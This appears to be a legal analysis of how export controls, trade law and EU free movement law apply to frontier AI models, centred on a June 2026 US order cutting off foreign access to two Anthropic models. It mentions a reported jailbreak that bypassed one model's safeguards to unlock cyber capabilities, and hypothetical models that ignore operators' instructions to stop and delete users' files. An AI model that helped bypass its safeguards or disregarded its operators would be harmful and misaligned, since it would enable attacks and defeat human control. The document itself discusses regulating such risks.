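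On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the company now needed a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including to its own foreign employees in the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, although the order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. Anthropic's API answered one user's automated test of Fable 5 until just before 10 pm.

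Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details, but it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign agency that could bypass the safeguards would gain some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5 users.

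Anthropic denied that the bypass was serious. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Government, private and in-house testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. It relied on monitoring to catch attackers, and kept customer data for 30 days to do so. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

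These are a developer's claims about its own product. The reported warning to the government was more alarming. Mondaq cites press reports that an American company told senior officials about a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved users were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned for a few users while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the company had addressed the risks behind the order, and that losing the models had weakened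 the cyber capabilities of American allies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. This did not in itself open Mythos 5 to the public, because it had been a limited release from the start.

Also on 26 June, another developer said it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A request can have the same effect as an order, and trade law may treat it as one. In *Japan – Semi-Conductors* (1988), a GATT panel found that the Japanese government's pressure on chip makers over their export prices amounted to an export restriction, although the companies had no legal duty to comply.

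### The American legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

Most licence requirements are in published rules, but BIS can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had used the letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

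The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in Boston would count as an export to Brazil. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* gives this as the reason the shutdown depended on nationality as well as location.

The letter cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
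- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

Some members of Congress were unsure what other legal authorities the department relied on. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked the department to identify all of them.

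The second provision is narrower than the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the provision concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the order covered every foreign national who was not a lawful US resident. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Critics mainly object that using a hosted model was not previously an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. A user in Toronto who sends a prompt to a server in Oregon receives an answer, but not the weights or the code. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought it lacked that power.

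It is also uncertain whether a model is "technology". The Act defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter identified no such item. The regulations do list "models" as a form of technology, but Mondaq traces that wording to at least 1996, well before regulators were considering language models.

The government's best case starts from the purpose of section 4817, which is to let officials act on new technologies before a list covers them. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, though he found the facts murky. The old opinions dealt with ordinary cloud software, whereas a frontier model can give its user a working exploit that the user could not have written. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) notes that remote access to controlled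 technology can already count as an export. A worldwide order also has a rationale, because a Russian agency could use an account in Canada. Congress also sometimes considers bills to confirm powers that an agency arguably already has.

This case is strongest when the model's answers contain controlled technology, and much weaker when a Canadian programmer asks it to tidy up a contract template. Requiring a licence for all use by all foreigners depends on the broader theory that access to the model is itself an export, but BIS had told companies for years that access to cloud software was not an export.

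### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, the order had cut off Legion's developers in Canada, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

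The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that normally governs judicial review of agencies. A challenger therefore has a better chance arguing that the department exceeded its powers than that it weighed the evidence badly. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026), so the government can still make the same legal claim in another letter.

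The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, might settle the question. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS control a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, but the wording could also cover an API if the model behind it counts as a controlled item.

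The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### From model weights to chips

The United States once wrote a general rule for models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added closed model weights to the control list in January 2025. JD Supra gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure China later put in its draft. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of models above that threshold to any country.

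The exceptions were broad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export the weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule did not cover open weights, or closed models weaker than the best open ones, apparently because its drafters saw little point in controlling a capability that anyone could download.

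In May 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed the control on model weights.

The replacement regulates chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* says it was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting time in Malaysia or Singapore on the most advanced American chips, which they could not lawfully buy but could apparently rent. BIS now claims that its rules have forbidden this since 2023. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides computing power above a set threshold to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The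 Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also imposed licence requirements, with exceptions, on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

The rule affects hosted models only indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts computing power that a data centre sells to a non-Chinese customer if the customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singaporean start-up that serves a model to clients in Shanghai could therefore cause problems for the data centre it rents from. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule, for much the same reason critics gave in June.

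No general American rule now requires a licence for a model's weights as such. An American developer putting a closed frontier model on a server in Frankfurt has to check sanctions and the older controls on end users, but no longer a compute threshold. The government can stop the transfer by sending another letter or creating a new listing. Mondaq suggests a temporary category on the control list, with published technical thresholds. Developers would then know in advance which models the government is worried about.

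### The EU Dual-Use Regulation

In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use items, which can serve both civilian and military purposes. It covers goods, software and technology, and sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU counts as an export. National authorities issue export licences.

Exporters always need a licence for items on a common list, Annex I. The 2025 edition has no entry for general-purpose AI models. It does cover systems and software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, but that wording does not describe a model that most customers use for emails and coding. Even if the list had an entry for models, published open weights would probably be exempt, because the list excludes software and technology in the public domain.

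A catch-all rule in Article 4 covers unlisted dual-use items. The exporter needs a licence if its national authority informs it that the item may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. This resembles the American is-informed letter, but the permitted reasons are narrower. An authority could use the rule to stop an export of model weights to a laboratory it suspects of weapons work, but not to deny a model to all foreigners because some of them might use it to attack a power grid.

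Article 9, the broadest option, lets a member state prohibit the export of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence, for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or for human rights considerations. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 for chip-making machines. In *Werner* (1995), the European Court of Justice held that public security includes a state's external security, so a government may take account of serious disturbance to its foreign relations. An order to prevent cyber-attacks on other countries could therefore qualify if the attacks would cause such a disturbance.

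All of these powers apply only if the model is an item that somebody exports. Closed weights sent abroad are probably software or technology, though they fit neither definition neatly. The list defines software, for example, as a collection of programs. The regulation's definition of export includes "making available" software in electronic form to people outside the EU. The more natural reading is that those people must be able to obtain the software, which API customers cannot do, but a government could argue that API access is enough.

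The regulation also covers technical assistance, such as instruction or advice. Under Article 8, an authority can require a licence for assistance with listed items if it informs the provider that the items may be for use in weapons. The rule might cover a model's instructions to a foreign user on operating a listed fermenter. But it was not written for automated answers, and it would not support a ban on the whole service.

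| Rule | Closed weights | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, rescinded 2026) | Licence above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for US and certain allied companies | Not covered | Exempt |
| US letter of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Licence for two named models | Licence for any foreign person | Not at issue, since both models were closed |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | No control | Indirect, through the data centre's chips | No control |
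| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Licence above any of three thresholds | Not covered | Uncertain for new releases |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | Not listed; catch-all or national controls may apply | Doubtful | Not listed, and public-domain exemption likely |

### What an affected ally could claim

If Canada complained about an order like the one of June 2026, it would probably have no claim under GATS for its citizens who lost access to the model. It might have one for a Canadian company that ran the model from an American data centre. It would have none for Canadians who work for American firms, because GATS covers foreigners who come to supply a service but excludes access to the ordinary job market.

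The order's definition of a foreigner also makes a discrimination claim harder. The definition covers companies incorporated abroad, but not the American subsidiary of a Canadian company. The subsidiary would keep its access and lose only the work of its foreign staff. Canada would have to show that such subsidiaries depend on foreign staff more than their American competitors do.

If the order also stopped shipments of model weights, and weights count as goods, any WTO member could invoke the GATT ban on export restrictions. Canada could also invoke the USMCA's commitment on data flows, since the order would stop the model's answers from reaching companies in Ottawa. The United States would reply that it had restricted a model and that the data stopped only as a consequence. Canada's reading is closer to the text, which contains no exception for indirect restrictions.

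Canada would then probably lose on the second question, whether the order's aim is a permitted ground. To defeat the USMCA's broad security exception, it would have to show bad faith. It could cite the criticism in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which notes that the US government published no criteria and was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. But both models returned within three weeks, which makes bad faith harder to prove. GATT's exception for military supply fits the reason given in Lutnick's letter, but not the order's worldwide reach.

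If the case were about weights and the United States relied on GATT's general exceptions, Canada's best arguments would be on necessity. The AI Diffusion Rule had exempted companies from certain allied countries. An EU general licence covers exports of most listed items to close partners, including Canada and the United States. The exemption of 26 June showed that Commerce could distinguish between users. The United States would answer that it needed two weeks to understand the bypass, and that on the first day Anthropic itself could not tell who was foreign.

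Canada could complain of unequal treatment even though the order treated it no worse than China. In *US–Shrimp* the Appellate Body objected to a rigid rule that ignored differences between countries, and Canada could make the same objection to an order that was aimed at military intelligence in China and Russia but applied equally to Canadian hospitals. The partial exemption is harder to defend, because it restored Mythos 5 to American infrastructure operators but not to Canadian ones. The order was arguably unfair to Anthropic if other American developers sold equally capable models, as Anthropic claimed, but trade law is concerned with discrimination between countries.

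Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. The United States would have to produce more evidence under the general exceptions, but could try to keep its evidence secret under the security exceptions.

Other allies have fewer options. Japan's 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States contains a similar promise on data flows but no procedure for taking a dispute to a tribunal. The EU and the United Kingdom would have to rely mainly on WTO law, so they would have a claim only for weights, if weights are goods, or for their own companies operating in the United States. A complainant must also normally allow 60 days for consultations before requesting a panel, more than three times as long as the June order lasted.

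An ally has a much stronger position against an exporting state when both are EU members. If France ordered a French developer to stop serving all foreigners, the Dual-Use Regulation would be relevant to customers in Canada, but it generally does not restrict supply to customers in Germany. France would have to justify cutting off the German customers under the EU's rules on free movement.

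## EU free movement law: treaty grounds and mandatory requirements

When an EU member state blocks a model from another member state, or orders one of its own developers to stop serving customers there, it restricts a freedom that the EU treaties guarantee. Articles 34 and 35 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU) prohibit restrictions on imports and exports of goods between member states, along with "all measures having equivalent effect". Article 56 does the same for services.

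A state can justify such a restriction on grounds in the treaty, which form a closed list, or on grounds from an open category that the EU Court of Justice has developed since 1979. Lawyers call the grounds in the open category "mandatory requirements" in cases about goods and "overriding reasons in the public interest" in cases about services.

| | Goods | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Article 36: public morality, public policy, public security, life and health, national treasures, industrial and commercial property | Article 52: public policy, public security, public health |
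| Open category | Mandatory requirements, such as consumer or environmental protection | Overriding reasons, such as consumer protection or preventing crime |

The treaty grounds can justify even a measure that openly treats foreign products worse, as long as the discrimination is not arbitrary. The Court has traditionally reserved the open-ended category of mandatory requirements for measures that do not discriminate by origin. A government that bars all foreign models but allows equally capable domestic ones therefore normally needs a treaty ground.

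The Court has sometimes been less strict. In *PreussenElektra* (2001) it accepted environmental reasons for a German law that made electricity companies buy renewable power from their own area, without saying whether the law discriminated. A government would be unwise to count on similar treatment for an AI ban.

Purely economic aims cannot justify a restriction under either the treaty grounds or the mandatory requirements. For example, a member state may not block a French model to give a local developer time to catch up.

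### Cassis de Dijon and mutual recognition

The open category comes from *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union better known as *Cassis de Dijon*. A German importer, Rewe, wanted to sell the French liqueur of that name, which contained 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. Rewe could import it without a permit but not sell it, because German law required most spirits to contain at least 32 per cent.

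Germany argued that its rule treated German and French drinks alike and so did not restrict trade. It also said the rule protected health, because admitting weak spirits of every kind would raise alcohol consumption. More broadly, it argued that if French rules determined what could be sold in Germany, the least demanding member state could end up legislating for all the others, perhaps without their knowledge.

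The Court rejected the German rule. A rule that applies to everyone can still obstruct trade, so Germany had to justify it. The Court accepted that, without common EU rules, states may keep restrictions necessary for mandatory requirements, "in particular" tax supervision, public health, fair trading and consumer protection. The words "in particular" leave the list open, and the Court has since added environmental protection, road safety and other interests. But Germany's minimum alcohol content did little for health, since consumers could already buy many weaker drinks. It was also unnecessary for informing consumers, since a label could state the liqueur's strength.

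The judgment is also the source of mutual recognition, the principle that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state may enter the others unless they can justify keeping it out. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)481* (2022), the principle ensures market access for goods that EU legislation does not cover or covers only in part.

Germany's worry that the least demanding state would set the standard for all is more serious for AI than it was for liqueur. A model may be lawful in France simply because France has no rule against it, even if nobody there has tested it. Its lawfulness in France is not evidence that it is safe, but under mutual recognition another member state must still give a reason for excluding it.

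### Public security

In *Campus Oil* (1984), the Court upheld an openly discriminatory measure in principle. Ireland had no oil of its own and only one refinery, which the state owned. To keep the refinery in business, Ireland made fuel importers buy part of their supplies from it at prices set by a minister. The Court accepted that public security could justify this because a country's institutions, essential services and even the survival of its inhabitants depend on oil. The justification held even though the refinery benefited economically, because the aim went beyond economics. According to *The evolution of the public security defence in EU free movement law*, the Court reasoned that energy is so closely tied to national security that states must be able to secure supplies even if the internal market fails to.

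A government that fears AI-assisted attacks on its power grid can draw a close analogy, because a successful attack would cut off the same essential services. A biological attack would threaten inhabitants' survival even more directly. Both forms of catastrophic misuse therefore fit the public security ground well.

A government worried about depending on foreign AI might also rely on *Campus Oil* to justify requiring hospitals and power companies to buy some of their AI services from a national developer, so that they would still have a supplier if a foreign state cut them off. The government would have to show that these services had become as indispensable as oil, which would be difficult while most of these organisations could still work without them.

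In *Werner* (1995), the Court ruled that public security includes external security, in a case where Germany had refused a licence to export a furnace to Libya. In *Leifer*, decided the same year, people were prosecuted for exporting industrial plant and chemicals to Iraq without a licence. The Court held that national authorities have some discretion over exports of dual-use goods that threaten public security. They may require the exporter to show that the goods are for civilian use. They may also refuse a licence because the goods are objectively suitable for military use, depending on circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country.

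Both cases concerned exports from the EU, but the Court gave public security the same meaning as in Article 36. A model that can carry out cyber-attacks may well be objectively suitable for military use. *Leifer* would therefore help France if it stopped the developer from supplying a country at war. It would help much less if France cut off customers in Germany, because the political situation there gives no obvious reason for concern. France could argue that hostile foreign agents might use German accounts, but they might also use French ones.

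France would also struggle to defend that order under the open category. In *Alpine Investments* (1995), the Court accepted a Dutch ban on cold calls by financial firms, including calls to customers in other member states, because it protected the reputation of the Dutch financial market. Since the ban also covered calls to Dutch customers, it would resemble a French rule that disabled dangerous functions for everyone, but not an order that spared French customers.

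### Public policy and public health

Public policy is the broadest treaty ground, but the Court has defined it narrowly. In *Église de Scientologie* (2000), the Paris branch of the Church of Scientology challenged a French law requiring prior authorisation for foreign investments that might threaten public policy, public health or public security. The Court held that a state can invoke public policy or public security only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. EU institutions can review the state's assessment of that threat, and anyone affected must be able to challenge the measure.

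The French law failed because it was too vague for investors to tell in advance which investments needed authorisation. A law that required approval for any foreign model that "may endanger society" would have the same defect. A law would be easier to defend if it specified the capability the government feared and the test it would use.

*Omega* (2004) leaves more room for national values. The police authority in Bonn banned a game in which players shot at one another with laser guns, using equipment from a British company. The authority considered that simulated killing offended human dignity, a principle at the top of the German constitution. The Court accepted the ban even though the game was lawful in Britain, because member states need not agree on how to protect a fundamental value. It also noted that the ban covered only games in which players fired at people.

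Under *Omega*, a government could argue for restrictions aimed at loss of control without relying on physical injury. It could say that human control over machines is part of human dignity in its legal order, and that a model that ignores its operators violates that value. The argument would be much stronger if the country's constitution or courts already supported it. A recent statutory shutdown rule would carry less weight than the long-established principle Germany relied on.

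A state could make the same argument from intrusions into other people's computers under EU free movement law as under the GATS public order exception, because preventing crime is a recognised part of public policy. As under GATS, the argument is weak if the only evidence is a single test.

The public health ground depends on what the product can do. In *Deutscher Apothekerverband* (2003), a case about a Dutch online pharmacy, the Court accepted that Germany could ban mail-order sales of prescription medicines, because a false or misused prescription could cause serious harm, but not sales of non-prescription medicines. A state that fears an AI-assisted epidemic has a health aim, but following this judgment, a court would probably distinguish between answers about pathogens and the rest of the service. For loss of control, the state has to show how people would be harmed, as it does under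 the WTO's life and health exceptions.

### What the open category adds

Mandatory requirements add almost nothing to the treaty grounds for restricting AI models over catastrophic misuse. The treaty grounds of public security and public health already cover mass harm, and they can justify a discriminatory measure, which mandatory requirements normally cannot.

The open category of mandatory requirements is more useful for loss of control when the likely harm is less grave. Suppose a foreign open-weight model deletes its users' files and ignores instructions to stop. Nobody's life is in danger, and the state may struggle to show a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. If the weights are goods, the state can plead consumer protection as a mandatory requirement. It could also ask the Court to recognise reliable human control of software as a new one.

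The Court has usually been willing to recognise new interests. In *Commission v Portugal* (2008), it accepted road safety and the fight against crime as reasons for a Portuguese ban on tinted film for car windows, though it found the ban excessive. A state that cited human control of AI as its reason would face the same scrutiny and would have to apply its rule to domestic models too. The open category of mandatory requirements therefore helps most if the state's tests show that a model disobeys but not that it threatens life.

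### The closed list for hosted models

The 2000 E-Commerce Directive prevents member states from relying on the open category of mandatory requirements to restrict many hosted models. It covers information society services, which probably include a general chatbot or a model that customers use through an API. The member state where the provider is established supervises the service, and other member states may not restrict it for reasons within the "coordinated field", meaning requirements for starting or running an online service. A biosecurity or shutdown test would fall within this field because it concerns the quality of the service and the provider's behaviour.

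Article 3(4), which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Ireland and Others* (2023) sets out in full, allows exceptions on four grounds:

- public policy, in particular preventing and prosecuting crime;
- public health;
- public security, including national security and defence;
- the protection of consumers, including investors.

This list is slightly longer than the one in Article 52 of the treaty, but a state cannot add to it. A state can invoke consumer protection if a hosted model deletes a private customer's photographs, but not if it deletes a company's accounts, because a company is not a consumer. The state that banned the wasteful kettle could defend its ban as environmental protection if the ban also covered domestically made kettles. But environmental protection is not on this list, so the state could not block a French chatbot on the ground that its data centre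 wastes electricity.

The Directive also requires that the service harm one of the four interests or present a "serious and grave risk" of doing so, and that the measure be proportionate. The state must first ask the provider's home state to act. If the home state does nothing, or too little, the restricting state may proceed after notifying the home state and the European Commission. These two steps do not prevent court proceedings or criminal investigations. A government can therefore act before a catastrophe occurs, but it must prove the risk.

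In an urgent case, the state can act first, but it must then notify the Commission and the home state as soon as possible and explain the urgency. In *Airbnb Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a provider could resist a French measure because France had not given notice of it. The Austrian court in *Google Ireland* asked whether a provider can also resist a measure when the state claims urgency but never sends the later notice, but the Court of Justice did not need to answer.

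The Directive does not apply to every rule that affects a model. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025* quotes the provision that leaves requirements for "goods as such" outside the coordinated field. If open weights are goods, a ban on the weights themselves would probably fall outside that field, and the state could rely on mandatory requirements. But if the state orders a French website to remove the file, it also restricts the website's hosting service, so it would probably need one of the Directive's four grounds for that order.

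The limits in Article 3(4) apply to the state where the customers are. A home state that stops its own developer from serving customers elsewhere in the EU must instead justify the restriction under the treaty.

### Google Ireland and the later rulings

*Google Ireland* concerned a 2021 Austrian law on communication platforms. It required platforms to set up procedures for complaints about illegal content, publish regular reports and appoint a responsible representative. The law covered domestic and foreign platforms unless they fell below thresholds for both users and turnover in Austria. The Irish companies that provide Google's, Meta's and TikTok's services objected that Ireland, their home state, was responsible for regulating them.

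The Court agreed that Austria could not use Article 3(4) for general rules of this kind. It relied first on the wording, which allows measures only against "a given information society service". It also relied on the procedure, which requires a state to ask the home state to act. A state cannot do this unless it knows which provider it is concerned about, and a general law may cover providers that nobody has identified. Finally, the Court reasoned that general rules would subject each provider to the laws of its home state and of every state where it had customers, which the Directive was meant to prevent.

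A member state that breaks this rule cannot justify its law by proving it necessary. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that such measures are not permitted in principle, so courts need not examine whether they serve the public interest. A law barring every hosted model above a certain size would therefore fail against a French provider even if those models were dangerous.

In May 2024 the Court applied the same approach to Italian rules for online intermediaries and search engines. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms principle of free movement of services* reports that companies established in Ireland or Luxembourg had to join an Italian register, supply economic information and pay a contribution. The Court found these obligations contrary to EU law. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), one reason was that they appeared general and abstract.

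On 16 June 2026 the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, gave states a way to enforce general laws through individual orders. Two Czech companies had challenged French rules that required pornographic websites to verify users' ages. In a joined case, the French company Coyote System challenged rules that let the authorities stop driving apps from revealing certain police checks. According to Szpunar's opinion, those bans could last only two or twelve hours at most, depending on the check, and cover roads within at most ten kilometres of it, or two in a built-up area.

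France could not impose either obligation on all foreign providers by general law. *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* (García Vidal, 2026) explains that a criminal or public-safety purpose does not exempt a law from the Directive. But the French laws also provided for a formal notice or order to each provider. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026) reports that such notices may count as measures against a given service, because they are addressed to particular companies.

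The Court accepted that protecting minors fell under public policy and that the restrictions on police-check information fell under public security. It left the French court to verify the remaining conditions. These include the request to the home state and the notifications, except in urgent cases (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Member States may require age verification for users of pornographic websites*, 2026).

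A member state could therefore write a general biosecurity standard for hosted models and enforce it against foreign providers one order at a time. An authority could send the same order to ten companies, but it would need evidence about each company's service and would have to give the home state a chance to act in each case. *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability* (Sousa, 2026) likewise emphasises that the orders must concern identified operators whose services can harm the protected interest.

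The scope of the 2026 ruling is still uncertain. Law professor Steve Peers notes in the Irish Examiner article *EU Court of Justice ruling may have just radically changed social media* that the judgment does not mention the Digital Services Act, the EU's newer law on online platforms. He thinks later cases could hold that the Act prevents national governments from regulating the largest platforms, because it gives that task to the Commission. Such a holding would affect models built into those platforms more than models offered through a standalone API.

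### A French provider

Suppose a French company offers a hosted model to customers in Finland through an app and an API. Finnish government testers find that the model gives detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and Finland wants to block it. The company says its filters make the model safe, but no independent body has checked the filters.

If Finland passes a law requiring every hosted model to have a Finnish biosecurity certificate, it can apply the law to Finnish providers as far as the AI Act allows, but not directly to the French company. Under *Google Ireland*, the company wins a challenge to the requirement without having to show that its model is safe.

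Finland can instead prepare an order against this one service, citing public health and public security. It first sends its findings to France and asks the French authorities to act. France might require better filters, which could solve the problem. If France does nothing or its measures are inadequate, Finland notifies France and the Commission, then issues the order. If the testers find that people are already using the model to obtain a pathogen, Finland can block it immediately and notify them afterwards.

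The Commission then examines the order. If it considers the order unlawful, it asks Finland to withdraw it, but Finland may proceed in the meantime. The company can also sue in a Finnish court, which may refer questions to the Court of Justice. France's view that the model is safe doesn't bind Finland, but Finland would have to show that France's response was inadequate. The dispute would then depend on the testers' evidence and on whether a milder order would have been enough.

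If the testers had found only that the model ignored instructions and damaged business customers' files, Finland would have a much weaker case. It could argue that the model threatened public security, or that its behaviour resembled a computer crime. If both arguments failed, Finland could not rely on the open category, even if it had treated French and Finnish models alike.

Any Finnish restriction must also be compatible with the AI Act. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that EU law now occupies the field of AI safety and limits what member states can do there.

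### An American provider with an Irish subsidiary

Now suppose the model comes from an American developer and the Finnish test results are the same. If the developer serves Finland directly from the United States and has no company in the EU, the Directive's home-state rule does not apply. The developer cannot invoke the freedom to provide services either, just as the Swiss lender in *Fidium Finanz* could not. Free movement law therefore does not prevent Finland from requiring a certificate from all such providers by general law, even without relying on one of the four grounds. Finland must still comply with the AI Act and any WTO commitments.

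An Irish subsidiary changes the result if it provides the service itself. If it contracts with European customers, manages their accounts and runs the service for them from a permanent base in Dublin, Finland must treat Ireland as the home state and follow the same steps as it would with France. This applies even if the subsidiary has an American parent. The companies in *Google Ireland* belonged to American and Chinese groups, and the Court still treated Ireland as their home state.

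A subsidiary that only lobbies regulators or finds customers for its parent would probably not have this effect. Under the Directive, a provider is established where it actually carries on its business from a fixed base for an indefinite period, and servers alone do not count as an establishment. If a group has several establishments, the relevant one is the one from which it provides the service. Finland could therefore argue that the American parent still provides the model, especially if customers contract with the parent and the Irish office has no say in how the service runs.

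The answer is less certain between these two situations, where the Irish company might sign the contracts and handle complaints while engineers in California control the weights, the filters and every update. *Google Ireland* assumed that the Irish companies provided the services, so it offers little guidance on how much control a subsidiary needs to count as the provider.

The distinction gives a foreign developer a reason to serve Europe through a substantial Irish company, because a single member state then has fewer ways to exclude its model. It also makes Ireland responsible for a model that Irish authorities may be unable to examine without the parent's help. If the parent refused to cooperate and Ireland took no effective action, Finland could treat Ireland's response as inadequate and proceed with its own order.

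## What the EU AI Act leaves to national governments

A member state can use the grounds in the EU treaties only where EU legislation has not settled the matter. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets common rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, if necessary by taking a model off the market. National governments keep few comparable powers.

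### How common rules displace treaty grounds

When EU legislation regulates a subject exhaustively, which lawyers call full harmonisation, courts judge national measures against that legislation rather than the treaties. The EU legislature has already weighed safety against free movement, so a state may do only what the legislation allows. For example, EU law sets the safety objectives for electric kettles. A state can't add a stricter standard for handles, but it can use the procedure in that law to take a kettle that scalds people off the market.

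The same reasoning applies to exports within the EU. In *Hedley Lomas* (1996), the United Kingdom had refused to license exports of live sheep to Spain because it believed Spanish slaughterhouses were ignoring an EU directive on stunning. The Court of Justice held that the United Kingdom could not rely on the treaty's grounds for restricting exports, since the directive already harmonised the protection of the animals. Similarly, France could not stop a French developer from supplying German customers because Germany was enforcing the AI Act badly. In *Fidenato*, which concerned genetically modified maize, the Court held Italy to the conditions in EU food law.

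According to Recital 1, the AI Act is intended to ensure the free movement of AI-based goods and services, and so to prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Article 1 lists what the Act regulates, including the placing of general-purpose models on the market. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, changed only one item in that article, adding somewhat larger companies to the small businesses that the Act's innovation measures are meant to help.

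A government could still argue that the Act does not fully harmonise the rules on AI models. Recital 1 mentions AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot app, but not the models inside them, and recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Act requires little more than documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, so a state might conclude that it can regulate the safety of those models.

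That argument is reasonable for a small model but weak for a frontier model. Chapter V of the Act sets safety duties for the most capable models, and Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce them. If Finland required its own biosecurity certificate for such models, it would be regulating a risk that the EU legislature has already assigned to the Commission.

The Act leaves several neighbouring subjects wholly or partly open:

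| Subject | What remains open | Use against a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Member states keep their competence; the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Possible, but other EU law still applies |
| Research and testing before release | The Act does not apply, except to tests in real-world conditions | A state might regulate a laboratory on its territory |
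| Workers' rights | States may protect workers further when employers use AI | Only for use at work |
| Remote biometric identification | States may restrict its use more strictly | Very little |
| Personal data | EU data protection law continues to apply | An authority can stop unlawful processing |
| Consumer protection and product safety | Other EU legislation continues to apply | Only on the grounds in that legislation |
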